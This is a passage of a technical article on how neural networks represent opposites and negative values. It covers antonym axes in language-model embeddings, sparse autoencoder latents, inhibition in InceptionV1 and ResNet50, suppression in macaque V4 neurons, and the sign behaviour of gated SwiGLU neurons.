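Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the vectors of the two words in pair $j$. Averaging reduces the influence of anything peculiar to one pair.

The ends of such an axis are opposites by construction, so the test is where other words fall. Kozlowski and his coauthors projected 301 words onto 28 axes and compared the results with a survey of 1,750 Americans, in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale. In Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the axis. The order of words along an axis, including those between its ends, therefore carries meaning. But the correlations don't show where zero lies, because adding the same constant to every word's projection would leave them unchanged.

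The 28 axes also overlap. If they were independent, any three components would account for about 11 percent of the variance in the words' projections, but the first three accounted for 40 to 55 percent. The first component ran from bad to good in all three models. The second ran roughly from bland to vibrant, and the third from calm to active. In the 1950s, psychologists found a similar structure in human ratings, with dimensions for good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive.

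Because of this overlap, moving a word along one axis also moves it along others. Adding $c\,d_1$ to a word's vector, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are axes of length one, changes its projection on the second axis by

$$c\,d_1 \cdot d_2 = c\,\cos(d_1, d_2)$$

Many of the cosines between axes were between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, moving a word along one axis also shifts it along the other by 30 percent as much. To see whether such shifts affect a model's answers, Kozlowski and colleagues moved each word's vector by 35 percent of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model which of two antonyms better fit the word. For example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model rate it as kinder. These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the axes and averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned axes in the smallest model.

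Agreement with human ratings suggests that the overlap between axes reflects associations in meaning, rather than just interference from fitting too many features into the space. The cosines between axes had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlations between the same scales in the survey. Applying a transformation that removes correlations between dimensions made the words' projections agree about 20 percent less well with human ratings. The negative end of a kind–cruel axis therefore also represents hardness and badness in general, which are associated with cruelty.

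The same pattern holds inside the network, where people usually steer models. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes from activations of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The axes' correlations with human ratings ranged from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Steering words in both directions along each axis again produced side effects in proportion to the cosines, although the larger model responded much less to steering. They reversed the sign of the effects of negative steering and averaged them with the effects of positive steering, so the averages can't show whether the two directions work equally well.

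An axis made by subtraction is also weak evidence that the model stores the contrast along one direction. Suppose a model has separate features for hot and cold, at right angles to each other. Hot minus cold has a cosine of 0.71 with the hot feature and −0.71 with the cold feature, so hot words get positive projections and cold words get negative ones. A text that activates both features equally and a text that activates neither both project to zero, although the model represents them differently.

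### Sparse autoencoder latents for opposites

SAEs make it possible to look for opposites without building an axis first. *Empirical insights into feature geometry*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, used SAEs for layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. The researchers searched the automatically generated descriptions of latents for opposite concepts and assembled 20 antonym pairs. They then computed the cosine between the opposite latents in each pair, separately for encoder and decoder vectors. If several latents matched a concept, they computed it for every combination.

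As a baseline, they drew 20 random pairs of latents. The average cosine for antonyms was close to the random average in the encoder and the decoder at both layers. Some related latents had unusually large cosines, but not consistently. To check that the method could detect similarity, they compared each latent's encoder vector with its own decoder vector and found average cosines of 0.72 to 0.76.

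They then searched all pairs of decoder vectors for those that pointed in the most nearly opposite directions. The descriptions of the latents they found have no obvious relation:

| Layer | Cosine | One latent | The other latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Measurements and conversions |
| 10 | −0.96 | Sports injuries | Celestial bodies |
| 10 | −0.92 | Cooking and recipes | Baseball games and players |
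| 20 | −0.99 | Beginning of a text | Technical jargon and programming |
| 20 | −0.96 | Scientific research and modeling | Lubrication and mechanical properties |

Chance can't explain these cosines. Each SAE has about 16,000 latents, which form about 134 million pairs, and the model's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. If the decoder vectors pointed in random directions, the lowest cosine among an SAE's pairs would be around −0.12.

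Cooking and baseball may not be a real case of the toy model's unrelated pairs, because the latents' descriptions may be wrong. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that nearly opposite latents tend to be frequently active, and a latent that is active on a large share of all text probably does something broader than detect recipes. Choosing antonyms by their descriptions has a similar weakness, since two latents with opposite descriptions may not respond to the two sides of the same contrast.

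Even with perfect labels, a lack of opposite latents would be weak evidence against a signed axis in the model, because SAE training can favour latents that don't reveal one. Suppose again that hot is (3, 1) and cold is (3, −1), and that all decoder vectors have length one. An SAE could use one latent for what the words share, (1, 0), and, since its activations can't be negative, two opposite latents for the contrast, (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each word would then need two active latents, with activations of 3 and 1. Alternatively, the SAE could use a separate latent for each word, with a single activation of about 3.16. Both options reconstruct the words exactly, but training penalises activity, so it favours the second, which has fewer active latents and a smaller total activation. The two decoder vectors in that option have a cosine of 0.8 rather than −1.

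The forum study found average cosines that were not close to −1 or 0.8. A plausible reason is that other latents represent most of what the antonyms share. With only 20 pairs per layer, the averages could also hide a few pairs with opposite directions.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found such pairs in a dictionary of features learned from DINO, a vision model. The vectors for left and right are nearly opposite, as are those for white and black. We would expect this from the toy model, because a small patch of an image rarely has both properties at once, whereas a text can discuss both hot and cold. These examples show that opposite meanings can get opposite directions, but not how often this happens.

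### The tokens that a latent raises and lowers

Another way to look for an opposite is to ask which words a latent makes less likely. If a latent has activation $z$ and decoder vector $d$, it adds $z\,d$ to the reconstruction of the residual stream. Ignoring later layers and the final normalisation, this changes the score of each possible next token $y$, the $\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)$ of the earlier formula, by

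$$\Delta(y) = z\; \gamma(y) \cdot d$$

Researchers compute $\gamma(y) \cdot d$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary and list the tokens with the highest and lowest values. These are the tokens that the latent raises and lowers most.

Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE latents, has a page for a latent in the small version of GPT-2 with the description "terms related to the act of cleaning". The tokens it raises most include "liness", "cleaner", "ashore" and "linen". Most make sense as continuations. For example, "liness" completes "cleanliness", and things wash "ashore". The tokens it lowers most are "yip", "sson", "uld", "ional" and other fragments. If the negative end of this direction meant the opposite of cleaning, they should include words like "dirt" or "filthy".

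This is only one latent, chosen as an illustration, but there are general reasons to expect such a result. Any vector, even a random one, has ten lowest values. Training also has little influence on unlikely tokens, because the derivative of the model's loss with respect to an incorrect token's score equals the probability the model gives that token. If "yip" has a probability of one in a million, the latent can lower its score with almost no effect on the loss. By contrast, "dirt" is a likely word in a text about cleaning, so lowering its score would do little to reduce the loss. Antonyms appear in similar contexts, which brings their vectors together and also keeps them off each other's lists of lowered tokens.

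Zhou and colleagues provide somewhat more systematic evidence. They inspected about 50 latents for each of about 20 negated prompts and found 13 that they could interpret. For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one latent raised "Windows" and ".exe". The raised tokens generally fit the concept, while the lowered ones were mostly uninterpretable. They had selected latents that increased the gap between the right and wrong answers, so a latent that lowered the wrong answer could also have qualified. Still, 13 latents inspected by hand are a small sample.

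Lowered tokens can have a clear meaning without being opposites. Neuronpedia lists a latent from a related kind of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, described as "antagonism", whose most lowered tokens include "antagonistic" and "antagonism". This makes more sense as a way to avoid repeating a word than as a way to represent its opposite. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found that over 80 percent of neurons that detect particular tokens have output vectors pointing away from the tokens that activate them. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in the outputs of whole attention layers. When a prompt ruled out Europe, for example, attention lowered "Europeans" and "european". An AI annotator found lowered tokens related to the negated concept in more than 30 percent of examples, and raised tokens related to its negation in more than 80 percent.

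Vectors built from contrasts give a different result. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 different emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Here the lowered tokens often do name opposite feelings:

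| Vector | Raised tokens | Lowered tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning latent, GPT-2 | liness, cleaner, linen | yip, sson, uld |
| Antagonism latent, Gemma 2 2B | iomanip, DeleteBehavior, nodeList | antagonistic, antagonism, Lightboxes |
| "Sad" vector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | grief, tears, lonely | excited, excitement |
| "Nervous" vector, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | nervous, anxiety | enjoyed, celebrating, proud |

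Joy and sadness also had a negative cosine in this study. Part of the opposition comes from subtracting the average emotion vector, which makes the 171 vectors add up to zero. If the vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between two of them must then be −1/170, or about −0.006. Similar emotions such as sadness and grief have positive cosines, so other pairs must have negative ones. The subtraction doesn't determine which pairs, however. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main dimension of variation correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Sadness and joy are therefore opposite relative to the average emotion, but before the subtraction their vectors could have been as similar as those for hot and cold.

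## What suppresses a feature in vision networks and visual cortex

Something in the input can make a feature less active, just as a latent can make some words less likely. This is easy to study in vision networks because researchers can look at the images that lower a unit's pre-activation. But many of these networks use ReLU, which outputs 0 for every negative pre-activation, so an image that barely fails to excite a unit (−0.1) gives the same output as one that strongly suppresses it (−8).

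### Two ways to reach zero

When every neuron in a network uses ReLU, the activations $a_i$ that reach a neuron are never negative, so each input raises or lowers the pre-activation according to the sign of its weight $w_i$. The pre-activation is a bias plus excitation minus inhibition:

$$z = b + E - I, \qquad E = \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i a_i, \qquad I = \sum_{w_i < 0} |w_i|\, a_i$$

Suppose a banana detector has a bias of −0.1 and gives these values for four pictures:

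| Picture | Excitation | Inhibition | Pre-activation | Activation | Activation without inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Snowy street | 0 | 7.9 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Duck with a yellow bill | 6 | 6.5 | −0.6 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Banana | 6 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.9 |

The street inhibits the detector the most, but removing that inhibition changes nothing, because nothing in the street excites the detector. Without inhibition, though, the detector would respond to the duck's bill more strongly than it now responds to a banana.

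The −8 does, however, measure how much more excitation the unit could receive and still stay silent. If someone dropped a banana in the snowy street, adding 6 to the excitation, the pre-activation would rise only to −2 and the detector would miss the banana. The same banana on the wall would activate the detector.

### Images that push a unit down

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) made images that activate a chosen neuron in InceptionV1. They started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the neuron's value. Changing the pixels in the opposite direction gives an image that lowers it. They remarked that optimisation usually gives one extremely positive example and, "if we're creative, a very negative example as well". They also showed photographs that produced negative values, including some only slightly below zero. InceptionV1 uses ReLU,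 so negative values exist only before the activation function.

Unlike photographs, an optimised image separates what suppresses a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If the photographs that produce a unit's lowest activations all show boats on water, a researcher can't tell from them whether the boats or the water suppress it. An optimised image contains what the optimisation added to lower the unit's activation, although the methods that keep such images from turning into noise also affect how they look.

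Researchers have since tested whether a unit is interpretable by showing people its most and least activating images and asking which group a new image belongs to. But a clear theme among the least activating images is weak evidence that the network uses that theme. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that even random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, though less often than single neurons do.

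### Opposing detectors in InceptionV1

The weights provide more direct evidence. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors, units that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. They take input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from early detectors with the same orientation are strongly positive and arranged in the shape of the curve. The weights from early detectors with the opposite orientation are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way lowers the later unit's pre-activation.

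The outputs alone would not show this. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article, reports that the units are active at only about 10 percent of positions in an image. At the rest, the output is 0, whether the position contains blank sky or a curve that bends the wrong way.

Olah and colleagues describe separate pathways in InceptionV1 for dog heads that face left and dog heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. The network also has a detector for black-and-white images that it builds mostly from negative weights on color features, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. A ReLU unit with only negative weights would need a positive bias to be active at all, so it would be on by default and turn off when its inhibitors appeared.

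In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their understanding of the curve detectors by writing artificial ones by hand. These responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations much as the learned ones did. The result supports their account of the whole circuit, but it doesn't isolate what the negative weights contribute.

The weights in *Zoom In* also simplify the network slightly. Many are products of the weights of two successive layers, which leaves out the ReLU between them. Suppose an early unit connects to an intermediate unit with weight −1, and the intermediate unit connects to a curve detector with weight 1. The product is −1, which looks like inhibition. But if the intermediate unit's output is already 0, the early unit can't lower it, so no inhibition reaches the curve detector. The list of neurons also omits some curve features. *The Missing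 Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used SAEs to recover detectors for orientations in the gaps between the known neurons.

Even with these gaps, the circuits show that describing only a unit's excitatory inputs leaves out much of how it works. For example, researchers often explain a rabbit detector as a combination of leg, ear and eye detectors. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract, argues that such explanations are incomplete because about half of the learned weights are negative.

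### Maximally tense images

The duck in the table is a maximally tense image, one that strongly excites and inhibits the same feature. Looking for such images is a way to find out what inhibition does in a ReLU network. A search for the highest and lowest pre-activations would miss the duck, because its value of −0.6 is not extreme. It would find the banana and the snowy street instead, where inhibition makes little difference to the output.

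To find tense images, a researcher needs to measure excitation and inhibition separately. For the layer just before the unit, these are $E$ and $I$. For earlier layers, a common substitute is the attribution of each neuron, which is its activation times the slope of the unit's pre-activation with respect to it:

$$A_i = a_i\, \frac{\partial z}{\partial a_i}$$

In the layer just before the unit, the slope is the weight, so the positive attributions add up to $E$ and the negative ones to $-I$. One simple measure of tension is the smaller of $E$ and $I$, or $\min(E, I)$. It is 6 for the duck, 0.5 for the banana, and 0 for the wall and the street.

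What appears to suppress a feature depends on the layer at which the researcher computes attributions. Suppose an intermediate neuron receives 5 units of excitation from a yellow patch and 4 units of inhibition from feathers, and passes a value of 1 to the banana detector. Attributions at the intermediate layer show slight excitation and no inhibition, while attributions one layer earlier show strong excitation from the yellow patch and nearly equal inhibition from the feathers.

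Attribution inversion shows what in a picture excites a detector and what inhibits it. The technique synthesises one image to match the positive attributions and another to match the negative ones. For the duck, the first might show a smooth yellow curve and the second a bird's face. A heat map of the original picture would be less informative, because the same pixels in the bill might both excite and inhibit the detector, and the two effects could cancel.

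An attribution atlas applies the idea to a whole collection of images. Images that excite or inhibit the unit in similar ways sit close together on a map, and synthetic pictures illustrate each region. Because attributions reflect only what affects the chosen unit, photographs of two different kitchens can be neighbours if the same kind of banana excites the unit in both. If several things inhibit the unit, such as duck bills and yellow road signs, they can appear as separate regions, whereas a single negative optimised image might show only one.

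Superposition makes tense images harder to interpret, because interference between unrelated features also produces positive and negative attributions together. Removing the negative attributions can distinguish interference from useful inhibition. Doing so corrects the readout when both features of the toy model's antipodal pair are active, but it makes the network falsely detect a banana in the duck example, where the inhibition was useful.

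### Look-alikes and opposites

Inhibition changes a ReLU unit's output only when something also excites the unit, so useful inhibitors should be features of things that would otherwise activate it wrongly. For example, a banana detector benefits much more from inhibition by duck bills, which share a banana's color and curve, than from inhibition by snow, which wouldn't activate it anyway. A duck bill is a look-alike that the network has to distinguish from a banana, and few people would call it a banana's opposite.

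For curves and dog heads, a feature's opposite is also its look-alike. A curve that bends the other way has the same thickness and radius and many of the same edges, and differs only in orientation. A left-facing dog head shares almost everything with a right-facing one. Like antonyms, these opposites differ in only one property, and they inhibit each other because they are so similar.

Like "animal", most objects have no opposite in this sense. An object detector's most useful inhibitors are therefore likely to be look-alikes with no special relation in meaning, and a good detector may need many of them. So even a clear and consistent inhibitor is poor evidence for a signed axis. If duck bills inhibit a banana detector, the detector still doesn't represent duck bills with negative values, because ReLU removes those values.

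### Suppression below a baseline in visual cortex

Biological neurons have a similar limit, since a firing rate can't be negative. But many fire even when nothing interesting is in view. A neuron that fires 20 times a second in front of a gray screen can drop to 5 when a suppressing image appears, and this drop can affect other neurons. Such a neuron resembles a ReLU unit with a bias of +20. A neuron that is already silent can't fire any less, so its firing rate can't show suppression.

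Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied what suppresses such neurons. They recorded 453 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 394 in V4, a later area that responds to shapes, textures and colors. Each set came from two macaques, which viewed natural images for 120 milliseconds each. The baseline was a neuron's average firing rate during the 300 milliseconds of gray screen before the images began.

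A session could include only 7,500 to 15,000 different images, too few for a thorough search. The researchers therefore built a digital twin of the neurons, a model that predicts their responses to any image. It passes the image through an existing network trained to classify photographs and predicts each neuron's firing rate from a weighted sum of the network's features. The twin was accurate enough for further analysis (a correlation above 0.4 on test images) for 443 of the V1 neurons and 205 of the V4 neurons. The researchers then ran 1.2 million photographs through it and examined those with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron.

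The neurons varied continuously from sparse ones, which respond strongly to a few images and hardly at all to the rest, to ones whose firing rates rise for some images and fall for others. Neurons with higher baselines tended to be less sparse. The researchers focused on the less sparse neurons and used a model of human similarity judgments to test whether each neuron's ten least activating images resembled one another more than they resembled random images. These images did so for all 168 V4 neurons in this analysis and for 281 of 315 neurons in the larger population. The 168 make up 82 percent of the V4 neurons that the twin predicted well, but only 43 percent of those recorded.

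This test is easier to pass than it sounds. The twin predicts each response from a weighted sum of image features, and the images with the lowest values of any such sum are similar to each other. Random directions often look interpretable, which suggests that many sums that correspond to no neuron might pass a similar test.

Recorded responses are better evidence. Franke and colleagues identified which of the test images (75 for V1 and 150 for V4) the twin predicted would produce each neuron's lowest response. The real responses to these images were below baseline in the less sparse neurons, but in the sparse neurons they were scattered across the whole range, as if the images had been chosen at random. The low end therefore carries information in only some neurons, and a baseline high enough for responses to fall below it helps explain the difference.

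In V4, an image's similarities to a neuron's most and least activating images together explained 23 percent of the variance in the predicted responses of less sparse neurons, compared with 4 percent when random images replaced both. Replacing only the least activating image also worsened the fit for these neurons, but made almost no difference for sparse ones. So the suppressing feature helps describe how a less sparse neuron responds to ordinary images, although the two features leave most of the variation unexplained.

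The pattern also appeared in three visual areas of the mouse. In both species, images that strongly excited one neuron often suppressed another, which suggests that the features that excite and suppress neurons in an area come from a common set.

### What the reviewers questioned

*eLife* published the study with two reviews. One reviewer called it "comprehensive and convincing", while the other raised several reservations. The most serious was that the twin failed to capture about half of the V4 neurons, which the reviewer thought might cast doubt on the V4 results. Franke and colleagues replied that V4 neurons have more complex preferences and that the model lacks information about the images' surroundings and order. They added that they had analysed only the well-predicted neurons. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the claim that such neurons exist, but the study doesn't show how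 common they are in V4 as a whole.

The same reviewer asked whether the images differed in effective contrast. The researchers had given all images the same total energy, but a neuron that doesn't add up light linearly may still respond as if one image had more contrast than another. The researchers conceded that contrast might explain some of the suppression.

The reviewer also asked what the suppressing dimensions are and how they arise, and noted that others had already reported suppression by particular images. The researchers acknowledged the earlier work and said their contribution was the broader principle of a shared set of features. They revised the text but added no analyses, and the reviewer then considered the points adequately addressed.

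The cause of the suppression remains unknown because the recordings measure spikes, which can't show whether inhibitory cells act directly on a neuron or the neuron loses some of its usual excitation. The study shows only that the response is lower, whereas the negative weights are visible in the *Zoom In* circuits.

### Opposites in V4, and a comparison with ReLU units

Gondur, Stan and colleagues tested suppression more directly in *A Tale of Two Tails* (2026). They too trained models on recordings from macaque V4, but they then showed the monkeys images the models had chosen. For each neuron, they searched 500,000 photographs for the ten with the highest predicted responses and the ten with the lowest. In a later session, the typical response to the high group exceeded 98.5 percent of the responses to random images. The typical response to the low group exceeded only 5.5 percent and was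 also lower than the response to the gray screen that followed, so the low images suppressed the neurons rather than merely failing to excite them.

Gondur and colleagues also tested whether the suppressing feature is the opposite of the preferred one. If it were, two neurons with the same preferred feature should have the same suppressing feature. They first tried their method on simulated V1 neurons that each prefer one edge orientation and respond least to the perpendicular one. For each neuron, they found the neurons with the most similar preferred orientation and those with the most similar suppressing orientation. The two groups overlapped heavily, as expected, because each simulated neuron's preferred orientation determines its suppressing one.

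In their 219 models of V4 neurons, the overlap was small, and it hardly changed when they shuffled the features among neurons. Knowing what excites a V4 neuron therefore barely helps predict what suppresses it. Franke and colleagues had the same impression from looking at their images but did not measure the relationship. These neurons seem to fit the "unrelated second concept" reading of a negative value, with a baseline firing rate as zero. A larger sample might still reveal a weak relationship, and the result depends on the 34 visual properties, such as contrast, color and curvature, that Gondur and colleagues used to compare images.

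Cortical neurons differ from ReLU units in the shape of their response distributions. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and large when a few images produce much stronger responses than all the others. Gondur and colleagues found these medians:

| Cortex | Skewness | ResNet50, after ReLU | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.17 | Early layer | 0.99 |
| V4 | 0.87 | Middle layer | 2.06 |
| Inferior temporal cortex (IT) | 0.69 | Late layer | 4.43 |

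Units in deeper layers of ResNet50, an image classifier, are increasingly one-sided, while neurons in later visual areas are not.

In another experiment, participants guessed which of two images would produce the larger response in a model of a V4 neuron or in a ResNet50 unit. For V4, they did best after seeing both the most and the least activating images. For ResNet50, adding the least activating images to the most activating ones didn't help, and seeing the least activating images alone made people do worse.

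The banana detector suggests why this seems to conflict with the specific inhibitors in InceptionV1's circuits. Inhibition has its effect on images other than those with the lowest values, so a person who saw the snowy street would learn nothing about ducks. But when a neuron has a high baseline, every drop is visible in its output, so the images with the lowest values are a sensible place to look for what suppresses it.

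The least activating images did help when Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate ResNet50 units. Training on both extremes worked much better than training on the most activating images alone. They suggest that a network trained only on dogs may learn to tell breeds apart without learning that the unit doesn't respond to cats, airplanes and fruit. The least activating images can provide examples of what the unit doesn't respond to even if they share no common theme.

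Gondur and colleagues also measured how much the low responses add to object recognition. To match the accuracy of the full V4 responses, a classifier needed 2.5 times as many neurons if it could use only the upper part of each neuron's range. For ResNet50 units before ReLU, the ratio was 1.6. They conclude that those units' negative values were not informative about objects. But a ratio above 1 suggests the values held some information, even though the ReLU keeps ResNet50 from using it.

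## The two signs of a gated neuron in language models

Unlike ResNet50's units, the gated neurons in most current language models can pass strongly negative values on to the rest of the network.

### What gating does to the sign

An ungated neuron reads the residual stream with one weight vector. A SwiGLU neuron has two, a gate vector and an up vector. It passes the gate reading through SiLU and multiplies the result by the up reading. If $x$ is the residual stream after the rescaling that precedes every MLP, and $w$ is the neuron's output vector, then

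$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad a = \text{SiLU}(g)\,u, \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\,w$$

SiLU keeps the sign of its input, so the activation $a$ is positive when $g$ and $u$ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ:

| Gate $g$ | Up $u$ | SiLU($g$) | Activation $a$ | What the neuron adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.858 | 11.43 | $w$, strongly |
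| 3 | −4 | 2.858 | −11.43 | $-w$, strongly |
| −3 | 4 | −0.142 | −0.57 | $-w$, weakly |
| −3 | −4 | −0.142 | 0.57 | $w$, weakly |

People call the gate open when $g$ is positive and closed when it is negative, but a closed gate still lets a little through. The ratio between the two cases is simple:

$$\frac{|\text{SiLU}(-g)|}{\text{SiLU}(g)} = \frac{1 + e^{-g}}{1 + e^{g}} = e^{-g}$$

A gate of −1 therefore passes 37 percent as much as a gate of 1, and a gate of −3 passes 5 percent as much as a gate of 3. SiLU never falls below −0.28, however negative the gate is. With a negative gate, the activation's magnitude can't exceed $0.28\,|u|$, so $|u|$ would have to reach 41 to match the 11.43 in the first row.

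So a strong activation of either sign almost always means that the gate is open, in which case the activation has the same sign as $u$. A weak activation is ambiguous. For example, the neuron would also reach 0.57 with a slightly open gate of 0.5 and an up reading of 1.83.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out a symmetry in this formula. Reversing the up vector changes the sign of $a$, but if the output vector is reversed as well, the neuron still adds the same thing to the stream. Which pole counts as positive is therefore an accident of training, and a researcher who looks only at positive activations is choosing one side of each neuron arbitrarily. The gate vector can't be reversed in the same way, because that would turn open gates into closed ones.

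### What the two strong poles have in common

Strong activations of either sign need an open gate, so the inputs that produce them share whatever property the gate vector detects. The up vector determines the sign. This suits pairs of opposites. Suppose again that hot is (3, 1) and cold is (3, −1), with a gate vector of (1, 0) for what the words share and an up vector of (0, 1) for how they differ. Hot gives an activation of 2.86 and cold gives −2.86. A text about tax law at (0, 0.5) gives exactly 0, because it has no component along the gate vector. A single ReLU neuron can't give hot and cold activations of opposite sign.

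The same wiring would work for Korean text and HTTP requests if both happened to open the gate. A gate's condition can also be so broad, for example "the next word is probably a noun", that meeting it hardly makes two inputs related in meaning.

Not every gated neuron can have two strong poles. If the gate and up vectors are identical, then $g = u$ and

$$a = u\,\text{SiLU}(u) = \frac{u^2}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

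which is never negative. At $u = 3$ the activation is 8.57. For negative $u$ it never exceeds about 0.48. If the two vectors are exactly opposite, the activation is never positive. A neuron needs gate and up vectors that point in clearly different directions to be strong on both sides, and most neurons meet this condition. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between the two vectors in 12 models and found it concentrated around zero. The weights therefore permit two strong poles in most neurons, although only running the model on text can show whether both occur.

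### Neurons that strengthen or weaken what they detect

Weights can also show what a neuron does to the direction it reads. Adding $a\,w$ to the stream changes the stream's own projection on the up vector. Ignoring the rescaling, the new value is

$$u' = u + a\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot w) = u\,\big(1 + \text{SiLU}(g)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot w)\big)$$

Suppose the gate is open and $\text{SiLU}(g)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot w)$ is 0.25. An up reading of 2 becomes 2.5, and a reading of −2 becomes −2.5. If the product is −0.25, the readings become 1.5 and −1.5. So a neuron whose output vector resembles its up vector moves both positive and negative readings away from zero, while one whose output vector points the other way moves them toward zero. These effects reverse when the gate is slightly negative.

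Gerstner and Schütze call the former enrichment and the latter depletion. They sorted every neuron into one of six classes using the cosines between its output vector and the two vectors it reads with, and treated a cosine as nonzero only if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

| Output vector compared with the up vector | Also aligned with the gate vector, in either direction | Not aligned with the gate vector |
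|---|---|---|
| Similar | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposite | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

In a conditional neuron, the gate detects something separate, which determines whether the neuron acts. For example, the gate might detect that a verb should come next, while the up and output vectors both represent the word "review". The scheme does not use the sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors because the symmetry makes it arbitrary. The cosine between the up and output vectors does not change when both vectors are reversed together.

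The 12 models came from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families and had between half a billion and 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze treat as representative, about 25 percent of neurons wrote along one of the directions they read. The share reached 50 percent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons belonged to the conditional enrichment class. The median cosine between up and output vectors fell below zero in the last layers of all 12 models, and depletion neurons appeared there. Some models, such as OLMo, also had many conditional depletion neurons in somewhat earlier layers.

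The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, but chance can't account for these neurons, since two random vectors in Llama-3.2-3B's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The cosines rarely came close to 1, which Gerstner and Schütze take to mean that enrichment neurons add related information as well as repeating what they read. For example, a neuron might read "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin". They suggest that early and middle layers use enrichment to add detail to the representation of a concept, and that the last layers use depletion to remove attributes that aren't needed to predict the next token. They had not yet tested either idea by removing the neurons.

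Earlier work found a different order in GPT-2, an ungated model, where neurons with opposite input and output vectors mostly appear in earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organised quite differently inside. They may be right, but GPT-2 also differs from the 12 models in age, size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating.

Enrichment is only suggestive evidence about what the negative side means. Stretching an axis at both ends is useful if the ends represent opposites, such as hot and cold, but it is equally useful if two unrelated features share the axis, because it strengthens both.

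### Near misses and exact opposites

Gerstner and Schütze noticed that a neuron's gate and up vectors often represent the same concept even though they are nearly at right angles. They call this double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both. A neuron with those gate and up vectors is strongly positive only when the input's dot products with both vectors are too, which narrows the set of inputs that activate it.

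Working out the other three corners gives a result that Gerstner and Schütze don't draw, but that matters for the reading of negative activations:

| Input | Position | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The concept | (2, 2) | 3.52 |
| Passes the gate, fails the up check | (2, −2) | −3.52 |
| Fails the gate, passes the up check | (−2, 2) | −0.48 |
| The exact opposite of the concept | (−2, −2) | 0.48 |

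Such a neuron has strong negative activations on near misses, inputs that share half of what defines the concept. These are analogous to the duck bill that resembles a banana. The input geometrically opposite to the concept produces a weak activation with the same sign as the concept's. If double checking is as common as the case studies suggest, it will often be wrong to read a strong negative activation as "the opposite of whatever the positive texts show".

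### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

One real neuron has a similar pattern. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) released *GLUScope*, a tool that keeps the four sign combinations separate. They ran the open model OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens of the type of data it was trained on, which took five days on one GPU. For every neuron, they recorded how often each combination occurred and the 16 texts that produced its most extreme values. Earlier tools for browsing neurons kept only the top activations, or the top and bottom ones.

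One example is neuron 9634 in layer 31, the model's last. Its output vector closely matches the direction that makes the word "again" more likely. Its gate and up vectors both match the reverse of that direction, and the cosine between these two vectors is about 0.72. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, their dot products with the two vectors would have the same sign about 75 percent of the time, which would make the activation positive. But in the data, one of the two combinations with opposite signs made up 67.7 percent of cases.

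| Gate, up | Share of cases | Effect on "again" | What the strongest texts have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | under 15% | Raises it (up to 3.48) | No obvious pattern |
| +, − | 67.7% | Lowers it (down to −5.12) | The next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| −, + | under 15% | Lowers it weakly | No obvious pattern |
| −, − | 17.3% | Raises it weakly (up to 1.58) | "Again" is the next word or a plausible one, for example after "once" |

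Angles between weight vectors predict signs only when the inputs centre on zero, so the actual figures can differ from 75 percent. A constant offset in the residual stream that opens the gate and makes the up reading negative would be enough to produce the surplus.

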